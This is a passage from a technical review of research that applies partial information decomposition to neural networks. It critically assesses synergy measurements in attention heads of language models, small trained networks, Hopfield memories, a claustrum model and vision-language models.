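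*Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* applies the same correction to single neurons. The null models are simulated pairs of neurons with random binary activity and enough independent noise to match the real pair's total information. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real value and the null average. It shows how unusual a pair is even when the pair has more synergy than every simulated one.

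## Attention heads in large language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method used to map synergy in the human brain to language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* reports that middle layers are mostly synergistic, while early and late layers are mostly redundant. The human brain has a similar pattern, with association cortex more synergistic than sensory and motor cortex. The team also disturbed and retrained the synergistic parts of the models, which is far harder to do in a human brain.

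Their main unit of analysis is the attention head. As a model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), a head scores the relevance of the tokens so far and combines information from them, weighted by those scores. Each layer has several heads working in parallel.

### From generated text to a ranking of heads

The researchers wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The simplest category contains requests to correct sentences such as "He go to school every day", and others contain requests for arithmetic, stories or dialogues that show empathy. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of every head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt.

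They then treated each head as a brain region and each generated token as a time step. For every pair of heads, they used ΦID to calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, and averaged each over prompts. A head's synergy and redundancy are the averages of these values over all the pairs that include it. As in the human study, they ranked the heads on each quantity and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

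In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this difference was highest in the middle layers. The same was true of DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were "experts", subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens. The researchers rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1 so that they could plot the models together. The plot therefore shows where synergy peaks, but not how much the layers differ.

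They also treated the pairwise values as link strengths in a network. In the synergy network, short paths of strong links connected most heads, while the redundancy network had more separate modules. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

To find out whether the pattern comes from the architecture alone, the team analysed Pythia-1B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout training. The middle-layer peak was absent at the start and appeared gradually as the model learned. Studies of adult brains have no equivalent untrained baseline, because every adult brain has already learned.

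This control shows that the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern, but training changes many things besides how heads combine information. An untrained model also produces nearly random text, so if each saved copy generated its own responses, as in the main analysis, the early and late copies processed very different tokens. Giving every copy the same text would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

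### One number per head

The length of a vector doesn't depend on its direction. Outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, although they could push the model towards opposite answers. A head whose outputs always had the same length would appear to carry no information, even if their directions varied. The synergy in this study therefore describes how strongly heads respond, not what they contribute to the next word. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification.

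Functional MRI has a similar limitation because it reduces the activity of a region's many neurons to a single strength. But with a language model, the researchers could have used the full vectors.

Using only 100 time points should have little effect on the ranking, because it inflates the estimate of total information from past to future by a similar amount for most pairs. For Gaussian variables, a standard approximation of this overestimate is 4 / (2 × 99 × ln 2), or about 0.03 bits. The overestimate is larger for slowly changing signals, because their neighbouring time points provide less independent evidence.

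A steady trend in the size of heads' outputs could matter more. A head that spreads its attention widely averages over more tokens as the text grows, and averaging many different vectors tends to produce a shorter one. If several heads' outputs shrink together for this reason, each will appear to predict the others.

### The redundancy measure in the code

The results almost certainly use minimum mutual information (MMI) as the redundancy measure, although the paper's methods section gives Williams and Beer's I_min. The researchers used software from Mediano's group, and the Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID* defaults to a Gaussian estimator and MMI. Riedl and Rosas also describe the study as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers.

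The two measures agree for Gaussian variables with a single target, but here the target is the joint next state of two heads, so anyone who followed the printed formula might get different values. BraiNets' public software adds to the confusion because the documentation for *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID* attributes its formula to the human study, but the function uses Varley's broader formula for synergy, not persistent synergy.

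Since the study used MMI, Varley's objection about unconnected regions applies to it. The objection may apply more strongly to heads than to brain regions, because when a head processes a new token, the information it receives about earlier tokens comes from the layers below it. That information doesn't include the previous outputs of the head itself or of other heads in the same or higher layers. Those outputs can affect the head's next output only by changing which token the model generates.

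When a head's strength at one token predicts its strength at the next, this is therefore mainly because the text and the layers below change gradually. Two heads can each be predictable for this reason without exchanging anything. Under MMI, their persistent synergy increases with their predictability, as it does for two slowly changing brain regions that do not affect each other.

A middle layer could therefore rank as synergistic because its heads follow different slowly changing features, such as the topic of a paragraph. Heads in early and late layers may respond more to the current or next token, which would make them similar and therefore redundant. This explanation fits the usual account of transformers, in which early layers process individual tokens and late layers prepare the next one. Such a difference between layers would still be an interesting finding about language models,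 but it would not show that middle-layer heads integrate information.

One way to test this is to pair a head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. The two could not have interacted, so any remaining synergy would come from how predictable each head is by itself. The study reports no such null model. Unlike NuMIT, it also does not match pairs for total information, so layers with more predictable heads have an advantage in the synergy ranking.

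The network comparison with the brain has the same weakness. If a pair's synergy depends mainly on how predictable its two members are, every predictable head will have strong links to every other predictable head, whether or not they interact. Such a network has short paths and few modules. The brain's and the language model's synergy networks could then share this structure because the researchers used the same measure on both.

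### Disturbing the synergistic heads

The strongest part of the study is its interventions, which most of the brain research lacks. In one experiment, the researchers disabled more and more heads, starting with the most synergistic. They gave the damaged model the text that the intact model had written, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. At each token, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the damaged model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.28 bits.

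Disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than disabling heads in random order (five runs per model). The same was true of experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. This measure shows that the output changed, but not whether it became worse.

A second experiment used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The team added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, to the redundant heads or to randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the synergistic heads and least when they disturbed the redundant ones.

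It is less clear that the heads mattered because they were synergistic. The synergistic heads were mostly in middle layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole model, so the difference in effect could be partly due to layer rather than synergy. Layers differ a lot in importance. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, removing certain layers sharply reduced mathematical performance. A better experiment would compare the effects of disturbing more synergistic and less synergistic heads in the same layer.

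Output size could also explain part of the damage. If the top-ranked heads happen to write larger vectors, disabling them will remove more from the model. Larger outputs do not automatically raise a head's synergy score, because multiplying a signal by a constant does not change its mutual information with anything else. Noise of a fixed size raises a related problem because it disturbs small weights more than large ones. The paper reports no comparison between heads with similar output sizes.

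The ranking may also identify heads with unique information. Subtracting the redundancy rank raises the position of any head that differs from the others, and MMI can assign synergy to two heads that each carry separate information. We expect disabling such a head to do more damage than disabling one with several near-copies, even if it never combines its information with another head's. The experiment fits the idea that redundant heads are easier to replace, but it provides less support for the claim that synergy itself drives performance.

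Earlier studies suggested that middle layers are less important, because models often still work after researchers remove some of them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration. Their own data could test this explanation, since their prompts range from correcting a verb to inventing a sport for Mars. If they are right, disabling synergistic heads should have a larger effect, relative to disabling random heads, on the harder prompts, but they report only the average effect over all prompts.

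### Fine-tuning half of the heads

The last experiment tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. The researchers trained only the most synergistic half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only the most redundant half, or a random half. They did this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers.

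The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. Each condition had five runs of 5,000 steps, with eight sampled answers per step. Training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training the random half (Hedges' g about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

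Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, with a correction for small samples. A large value can come from a large improvement or from little variation between runs in the same condition. If the runs in each condition had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a g of 5.0 would mean a difference of about 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, and a g of 1.4 would mean about 0.8.

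The advantage over the random half is uncertain. With five runs in each condition, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for g is roughly 0.1 to 2.7. The difference from the redundant half is much too large to be chance variation between runs. But repeated runs on one model do not show whether other models would behave the same way.

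The scoring method adds some uncertainty because the researchers tested each run at six points between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and kept the best score. If the six scores had the same true value and independent errors of 1 percentage point, the best would be about 1.3 points too high on average. This affects all three conditions, but it favours a condition whose scores fluctuate more. With errors of 1 point in one condition and half a point in another, choosing the best checkpoint would create a difference of about 0.6 points. Choosing the checkpoint on problems not used for the final score would avoid this.

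Layer position could again explain the result, since the synergistic half consists mostly of heads in the middle layers, where reinforcement learning may work better. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO training of the closely related Qwen2.5-1.5B caused the largest changes around layer 12, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. In other experiments with seven Qwen models, training a single layer recovered most of the gain from full reinforcement learning, and the best layers were usually in the middle. Neither study ranked heads by synergy.

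To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer and compare the results with training the less synergistic half. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the middle layers rather than from synergy.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by arguing that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in a model, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. The experiment does not test this directly. The effect was significant under one kind of training and not under the other, but showing that the two effects differ would need a separate test. The training data also differed: the supervised runs used OpenMathInstruct-2, and the reinforcement learning runs used the MATH training set. The reinforcement learning runs were also tested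 on MATH problems, so the gain shows better performance on new problems of a familiar kind, not transfer to a different task.

The difference may have other causes. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) compared how training signals spread across layers. It cites earlier work in which the top 30% of layers carried more than 80% of the signal under supervised fine-tuning. Under GRPO, the top 30% carried only 35.7%, slightly more than the 30% expected if every layer had an equal share. The two methods therefore use a model's layers differently, whether or not one of them encourages memorisation.

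Supervised fine-tuning can also work better when it focuses on the middle layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained only these layers and outperformed standard LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights, by up to 10.2%. They did not compare synergistic with redundant heads, so their result does not contradict the null result in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it suggests that the null result may not hold for other models and data.

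### A second team repeats the measurement

The closest replication is *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They used nearly the same method on five models, recording output lengths while the models answered ten school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They report using a Gaussian estimator and MMI, and they subtracted redundancy from synergy without first converting either to ranks.

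| Model | Where the synergistic heads were |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3 8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3 14B | A broad range of early to middle layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alternating with redundant heads through the intermediate layers |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad, noisy region away from the ends |

Zhang and colleagues count all five models as showing the same pattern, but their criterion would be hard to fail. It requires only that synergistic heads be concentrated somewhere away from the first and last layers, even if the region is off-centre or broken up. The results support a difference between the outer layers and the interior, but not a single smooth peak in the middle of every model.

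The pattern also depended on which parts of the model they measured. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. When they measured only the MLP outputs, synergy rose gradually with depth and was strongest in the later intermediate layers. Combining the MLP and attention outputs gave a clearer synergistic region in the interior layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had left out MLPs and listed this as a limitation.

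The second team's head ablations agreed with the first team's. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when the team disabled the most synergistic heads first, more slowly when it disabled heads at random, and slowest when it disabled the most redundant heads first. The other models showed broadly the same order. The team excluded the first and last layers, which removes the most extreme differences in layer position, but position could still matter among the remaining layers because this experiment did not compare heads within a layer either.

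They also tested whether middle layers represent abstract rules. They made sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. They then trained a simple classifier on one set of words to identify the pattern from what each layer added, and tested it on another set. It did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. This is good evidence that these layers represent relationships between words in a more general form. It does not link that ability to synergy, because the test examined whole layers and not the heads that ΦID had ranked.

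The replication strengthens the evidence that this procedure usually ranks interior heads as synergistic and that those heads matter for mathematical problems. But both studies use vector lengths, successive tokens and MMI, so comparing them cannot test the assumptions they share. The studies of cortical slices had a similar problem, although here the second team did collect new data and included larger models. The team did not repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so the reinforcement learning result still comes from only one model.

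The two teams also draw different conclusions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. They predict that stimulating the synergistic regions of a person's brain should impair their ability to transfer a learned rule to a new setting more than their ability to use the rule itself. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to computation in transformers and say they are not arguing that models and brains are equivalent. The evidence from language models supports Zhang and colleagues' narrower position.

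### Other ways of sorting heads

A different decomposition gave almost the opposite result, but that result is mostly an artefact. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) recorded which earlier tokens each head attended to most in 500 GSM8K examples. The analysis had no separate target, so it measured only how much the heads' choices had in common. Every group of three heads tested in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama came out as redundant.

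In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads shared about 6.215 nats of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. A head's pattern of attention over a whole problem is so detailed that probably no two examples produced the same one. If so, each head's pattern identifies the example, and any two heads appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated. Three heads will appear redundant for the same reason. The values for GPT-2, between about 5.4 and 6.2, are close to the same limit. Sampling bias usually inflates synergy about a target, but this analysis had no target, and the bias inflated the overlap between heads instead.

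Bouchaffra also gave each head an importance score, which adds the variety of its attention patterns to half of the information it shares with the other heads in its layer. In TinyLlama, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Heads in the middle layers can therefore stand out even on a measure that rewards shared information, which is quite different from synergy. The score was somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal was sometimes better.

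Other researchers use the vocabulary of information decomposition more loosely. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) sorts the attention heads of models that process both images and text by comparing each head's activity with and without each input. It calls a head "redundant" if the head has almost no information, which is not what redundancy means in PID. Its "synergy heads" are those left after removing the redundant heads and the heads that specialise in one input, so they need not be synergistic in PID's sense.

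Researchers can also measure a head's importance without estimating information. *Causal Head Gating* learns how far to turn each head up or down, then uses this to classify the head as helping with a task, interfering with it or being irrelevant to it. The method works with any text data set and has been applied to several Llama 3 models on grammar, common sense and mathematics. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not compare their ranking with direct measures like this one. If heads with more synergy also helped more than other heads in the same layer, the case for synergy would be much stronger.

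## Small networks whose states can be counted

The ΦID studies of language models reduced each attention head's output to a single number. In a network with few neurons, or few activity levels per neuron, researchers can instead count how often each combination of states occurs. They can also choose tasks known to require combining information, such as XOR.

### Learning to classify images

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (2017), Tax, Mediano and Shanahan trained 100 small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks were restricted Boltzmann machines, whose hidden neurons switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the image. The sources were pairs of hidden neurons and the target was the digit. The team used I_min and corrected for sampling bias by shuffling the data.

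Early in training, the neurons mostly learned the same information about the digit. Later they specialised, and unique information grew. About half of the neurons in a 20-neuron network lost information about the digit while the network kept improving. Tax and colleagues suggest that these neurons may have come to rely on synergy, or that training may have got stuck in local minima.

Analysing neurons in pairs misses information that requires three or more. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) therefore decomposed the information that all five neurons of a layer carry together about the label in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. Five is the largest number of neurons for which a full PID is practical. They summarised the 7,579 resulting parts in one number, representational complexity, which is the average number of neurons that must be read together to obtain a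 piece of information about the label. To calculate it, they took the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides each part and weighted it by that part's share of the total information.

In the two-bit copy, for example, only the synergy requires both sources. Under I_sx, the measure the team used, the complexity is therefore (0.415 + 2 × 0.585 + 2 × 0.415) / 2 = 1.21. It would be 1 under BROJA and 1.5 under I_min.

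Complexity also depends on how many activity levels each neuron has. For an XOR of two neurons with eight levels each, Ehrlich and colleagues report a complexity of 1.89. The same calculation for two binary neurons gives 1.42, because I_sx assigns more negative redundancy to them. Any non-negative measure would give 2 in both cases. Complexity values are therefore best compared within one type of network.

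The team restricted the neurons to four or eight levels during training as well as analysis, so the states they counted were the ones the network used. In 20 networks trained on MNIST, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. It also fell in the last small layers of 10 larger networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, and ended close to 1. In some set-ups it first rose briefly. An older measure that does not use PID also fell early in training, but not steadily, and it did not decrease from layer to layer, so the difference between layers depends partly on the measure.

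In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues gave every image a random label, so that a network could succeed only by memorising. Complexity eventually fell for the training images but stayed much higher for the test images, and they suggest using such gaps to study overfitting. However, the test labels were also random, so the network could not have any real information about them. Any information they measured there must have come from sampling bias, which mainly inflates synergy. We would therefore expect high complexity on the test images whatever the network had learned.

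Wider layers remain a problem. Ehrlich and colleagues argue against analysing a random sample of neurons, as Tax and colleagues did with pairs. A sample misses synergy among larger groups, and it can make information look synergistic when a single neuron outside the sample provides it. They propose merging neurons into groups and treating each group as one source. If each group contains d neurons, the true complexity is between the measured value and d times that value. For a layer of 1,000 neurons merged into five groups, a measured complexity of 1.2 would mean only that the true value is between 1.2 and 240.

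### Combining inputs and learning several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues tested whether synergy increases when a task requires a network to combine information. They trained ten networks for each condition, most with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The sources were pairs of neurons in one layer, and the target was the joint state of the next layer. They reported synergy as a share of the joint information, averaged over pairs. The main results use minimum mutual information (MMI).

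The simplest networks learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute the XOR of both. After training, the researchers disabled neurons one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Disabling the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the XOR networks.

They also trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. Copying networks trained this way could lose more than half their neurons, even the most synergistic ones, before performance suffered. XOR networks were still sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

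Proca and colleagues offer three possible reasons why synergistic neurons matter more: they may carry more information together, the task may require that information, or losing one neuron may destroy information it held jointly with many others. Another possibility is that some neurons always output zero, because the networks used units that do so whenever their total input is negative. Such a neuron has no synergy, and disabling it changes nothing, so a few of them among ten would make low-synergy neurons look dispensable.

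The measured synergy also depends on the choice of redundancy measure. In one standard solution to XOR, one hidden neuron fires only for the input (1, 0), another fires only for (0, 1), and the output is 1 if either fires. Suppose the next layer still distinguishes the three resulting patterns. Each hidden neuron then gives 0.811 bits of information about the next layer, and the two together give 1.5 bits. MMI assigns the pair 0.689 bits of synergy and I_min assigns 0.292, but BROJA assigns none, because the target is equivalent to a copy of the two neurons' states. Proca and colleagues found consistent results with MMI and I_min, but this does not show that the results hold for other measures, because both compare only amounts of information.

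The next experiments used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent stood on a platform with a pit in front and another behind, one of which contained a reward. The types of barrier around the agent encoded two or three bits, whose XOR indicated the pit with the reward. The agents learned by reinforcement learning.

Agents that had learned the two-bit task then trained on the three-bit version. The share of synergy rose, although they did not master the new task. Other agents moved on to longer platforms, where the reward was further away but the rule was the same. They learned every version, and synergy did not change significantly. This control shows that additional training on new tasks does not always raise synergy.

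The last experiments used recurrent networks, which feed their hidden layer's activity back into it at the next time step. Each network had ten hidden neurons and had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities, and some tasks added distracting stimuli in the other modality. Each network learned two tasks, one after the other or mixed together. According to the preprint by Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), networks in both groups trained for 80,000 steps in total.

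| Pair of tasks | Trained one after the other | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Same modality | Similar accuracy and synergy | Similar accuracy and synergy |
| Different modalities | Lower accuracy, lower synergy | Higher accuracy, higher synergy |

Networks that learned tasks in different modalities one after the other partly forgot the earlier task. Synergy's share was higher in networks that retained both tasks, and Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the ability to perform both. But these networks may also carry more information in total, which could raise synergy's share. Liardi and colleagues found that this share rises with total information even in random Gaussian systems, and the multitask experiment used a Gaussian estimator with MMI. Comparing each network with random systems matched for total information would test this explanation. Proca and colleagues disabled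 neurons only in the logic-gate networks, so they did not test whether the multitask networks depended on synergy.

### Whether synergy rises or falls with training

Ehrlich and colleagues found that information about the label became easier to read from single neurons while a network learned one task. Proca and colleagues found that synergy rose as networks learned more, but they measured information about the next layer's activity and compared networks with different sets of tasks. Both findings could hold for the same network, since it could spread its activity across many neurons to handle two tasks and still represent each answer in single neurons.

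The unique information in Tax and colleagues' later phase is consistent with the fall in complexity, since it requires only one neuron. The early phases fit less well, because Tax and colleagues found mostly redundancy, which also requires only one neuron, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues found high complexity. By analyzing pairs, Tax and colleagues may have missed synergy among larger groups, or the two kinds of network may learn differently. In the language model Pythia-1B, synergy in the middle layers grew relative to other layers during training, but that analysis also had no label as its target. These results do not support a general rule that learning raises or lowers synergy.

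### Redundancy as a training objective

Researchers can also use PID to train a network. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues, 2015) proposed using it to define objectives for individual neurons. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to memory.

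A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s. Each neuron adds up the other neurons' states, multiplied by connection weights, and takes the sign of the sum as its next state. If the weights are right, a network that starts near a stored pattern settles into it. The classical Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two neurons whenever they have the same state in a pattern. A network trained with this rule can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or about 14 patterns in a network of 100 neurons.

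For each neuron, the two sources were the input from the other neurons and the correct value in the stored pattern, and the target was the neuron's output. In Hebbian networks, redundancy was high below the capacity limit and collapsed above it. High redundancy is nearly the same thing as successful recall, because if a neuron's input makes it produce the correct value every time, the input and the correct value both determine the output and are therefore redundant. Blümel and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence.

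They then trained each neuron to maximise redundancy, using I_sx because its formula allows gradient-based training. They compared this goal with several others in networks of 100 neurons.

| Training rule or goal | Patterns stored per neuron |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | 0.14 |
| Redundancy | 1.59 |
| Information between output and correct value | 1.62 |
| Joint information from both sources | 0.85 |
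| Co-information (redundancy minus synergy) | None |
| Best tuned mixture of PID parts | 1.70 |
| Theoretical limit | 2 |

Maximising redundancy stored 11 times as many patterns as the Hebbian rule and also beat two more recent methods. However, maximising ordinary mutual information with the correct value did equally well, and this requires no PID. Blümel and colleagues argue that maximising mutual information works because it implicitly maximises redundancy, and note that above the capacity limit, redundancy falls with accuracy while mutual information stays high. But since redundancy is nearly equivalent to correct recall here, any successful goal would increase it. The best tuned mixture also gave almost twice as much weight to information unique to the correct value as to redundancy.

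The capacity figures measure only whether a network that starts in a stored pattern stays there. The main purpose of an associative memory is to correct noise, and above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, none of the methods could correct more than a tiny amount. PID training also takes a lot of computation, because each neuron must estimate the joint probabilities of its inputs and output.

### A model of the rat claustrum

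The claustrum is a thin sheet of grey matter connected to nearly all of the cortex. In a task that seems to depend on its front part, rats see a light, and a door opens five seconds after the light goes off. Rats that have learned to associate the light with a shock escape sooner than rats that haven't. PID requires repeated trials, but each rat can do the test only once, and electrodes record only a few neurons per animal. In *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum*, Sohn, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore applied PID to a recurrent network of 100 units that they had trained to reproduce the rats' escape times.

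A group of 24 units stayed active after the light went off, like some neurons in the claustrum. The two sources were scores for how well a decoder detected the light and the open door from the group's activity, and the target was each unit's activity. Under I_min, synergy rose as soon as the door opened and then declined. It was lower when the researchers inhibited the network during the delay or extended the delay to 180 seconds.

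The units could have produced this synergy just by adding their inputs. Suppose light and an open door are independent signals, each present half the time, and a unit's activity is the number of signals present (0, 1 or 2). Each signal gives 0.5 bits about the activity and both together give 1.5 bits, so the synergy is at least 0.5 bits under any non-negative measure, and 1 bit under I_min. Sohn and colleagues have separate evidence of nonlinear integration, because a nonlinear model predicted the group's activity better than a linear one, and the advantage was larger for high-synergy units.

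The decoder scores complicate the comparisons between conditions. If the decoder can no longer detect the light after a long delay, its score is zero on every trial, and a source that never varies cannot contribute synergy. Synergy could therefore have fallen because the network had lost the memory of the light, not because it had stopped combining the two signals.

Only 5 of 100 trained networks developed a claustrum-like group, and the results come from one of those five. Recordings pooled from several rats showed a similar loop in the neurons' collective activity, but it appeared much later after the door opened than in the network. Sohn and colleagues describe escape as faster when the group was more active in both rats and the network, yet the printed correlations between activity and escape time have opposite signs (0.65 and −0.16). They call synergy in the claustrum a hypothesis that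 needs testing in animals. The network shows one way to solve the task, and analyzing the other four could show whether synergy is a regular feature of that solution.

### Tests in larger networks

The main result with the closest counterpart in large networks is the effect of disabling synergistic units. Two teams found that disabling the most synergistic attention heads in language models did more damage than disabling heads at random. This agreement is encouraging, but all three studies used MMI, which can assign high synergy to units that merely carry separate information, and none compared units that carried equal amounts of information.

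The other results come from much smaller systems. Proca and colleagues repeated their logic-gate experiments, but not their multitask experiments, with 20 neurons per layer. Ehrlich and colleagues used larger image networks but could decompose only the small final layers. Blümel and colleagues tested redundancy as a goal for memory in networks of 100 neurons. Proca and colleagues' multitask result would be the easiest to test at a larger scale, because averaging over pairs of neurons remains practical in wide layers. Researchers could train a larger network on two tasks, mixed or in sequence, and check whether the difference in synergy remains when measured with BROJA and after matching for total information.

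## Vision-language models: what the image and the text each contribute

To decompose information inside a network, researchers first have to choose which units to treat as sources. The choice is simpler for a model that answers questions about pictures, because the image and the text can be the two sources and the model's answer the target. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied this approach to 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. Because the target is the answer the model gives, correct or not, the decomposition describes what that answer depends on and doesn't measure accuracy.

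### Three predictions for each question

All the questions were multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small. The team recorded the model's probabilities for the options with both inputs, with only the text, and with only the image. These models are not designed to run on one input, so the team replaced the missing input's embeddings (the vectors that represent it inside the model) with random noise that had the same average and spread as real embeddings.

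If the listed options' scores totaled less than 0.3, the team replaced the prediction with equal probabilities for every option. This prevents a model that gave all the options low scores from appearing confident about one of them.

They then used BATCH, an estimator that trains small neural networks to approximate the BROJA decomposition when the sources have many dimensions. They trained these networks on three quarters of each dataset and calculated the results on the remaining 500 to 1,083 questions.

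### Two groups of tasks and two groups of models

Synergy made up a large share of the information on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the picture. Information unique to the text dominated on Reefknot, which tests understanding of how objects are related, and on PMC-VQA, which uses medical images. Xiu and colleagues call the first two datasets "synergy-driven" and the other two "knowledge-driven".

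We would normally call some of this "knowledge" guessing. For example, one Reefknot question is about how a car and a window in a photo are related, and a model might prefer an answer without seeing the photo.

The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Correlation between | MMBench | POPE | Reefknot | PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 (not significant) | 0.43 |
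| Text-unique information and accuracy | 0.19 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Synergy and accuracy lost without the image | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Part of the correlation with accuracy may come from how well models follow instructions. The team counted an answer as correct only if the first token was the right letter, and some older models tended to reply in sentences. A model that gives the option letters little probability would have low accuracy, and the 0.3 rule would also remove its synergy.

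On both groups of tasks, InternVL and Qwen models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian models had more text-unique information. Within five families, the team compared small models with medium ones and medium models with very large ones on the synergy-driven tasks. In eight of the ten comparisons, accuracy and the share of synergy changed in the same direction.

### A second team using the same method

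In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 20 models to check their own method. The two teams share no authors, but they used the same estimator, kind of noise and threshold of 0.3. Sixteen of the 20 models belong to families that Xiu and colleagues had already studied. The second team used all four original datasets and added two.

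Where both teams report values for the same model, they agree almost exactly.

| Model | Synergy on MMBench, bits: Xiu | Fang | Text-unique on PMC-VQA, bits: Xiu | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.112 | 1.10 | 0.665 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 1.088 | 1.09 | 0.893 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.167 | 0.17 | 1.864 | 1.86 |
| Cambrian 34B | 0.630 | 0.62 | 0.698 | 0.70 |

Xiu and colleagues published their code and dataset splits, which may help explain the close agreement. The comparison shows that another team can reproduce the numbers, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the method both teams used.

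The newly added model and datasets provide a better test. The model is Qwen3-VL, and the datasets are MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image, and MMMU, which has college-level questions. Qwen3-VL 8B had 1.05 bits of synergy and 0.52 bits of text-unique information on MMStar, compared with 0.32 and 0.68 bits on MMMU. The split between tasks therefore extends to at least one new model family and two new datasets.

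Fang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the image. On MMBench, it fell by 7.0 to 13.1 percentage points for the Qwen, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision models, and by at most 1.5 points for Gemma 3. In their published table, the rank correlation between this drop and synergy is about 0.86. It is still about 0.70 without the Gemma 3 and Cambrian models, so the contrast between the two groups of model families does not fully explain the correlation.

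However, some of their numbers cannot be right. A yes/no answer holds at most 1 bit, but on POPE the four parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models. For Gemma 3 12B, the total is 1.38 bits.

The accuracies without images also look too high. Gemma 3 27B reportedly scored 55.8% on MMStar without the images and 56.7% with them. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and MMStar is meant to exclude questions that a model could answer from the text. The model may have memorised many of the questions during training, or the measurement may be wrong. This matters because the small loss of accuracy without images is the main independent evidence that Gemma 3 relies on the text.

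### Synergy as the effect of adding the image

Information unique to the image was below 0.03 bits for every model and dataset in the second study, and Xiu and colleagues also found very little. This doesn't show that the models ignore pictures, because masking the text also removes the question and the options, and a picture can't help a model choose between A and B if it doesn't know what they stand for. In the example of the car and the window, all four models shown gave each option 25% when they had only the image.

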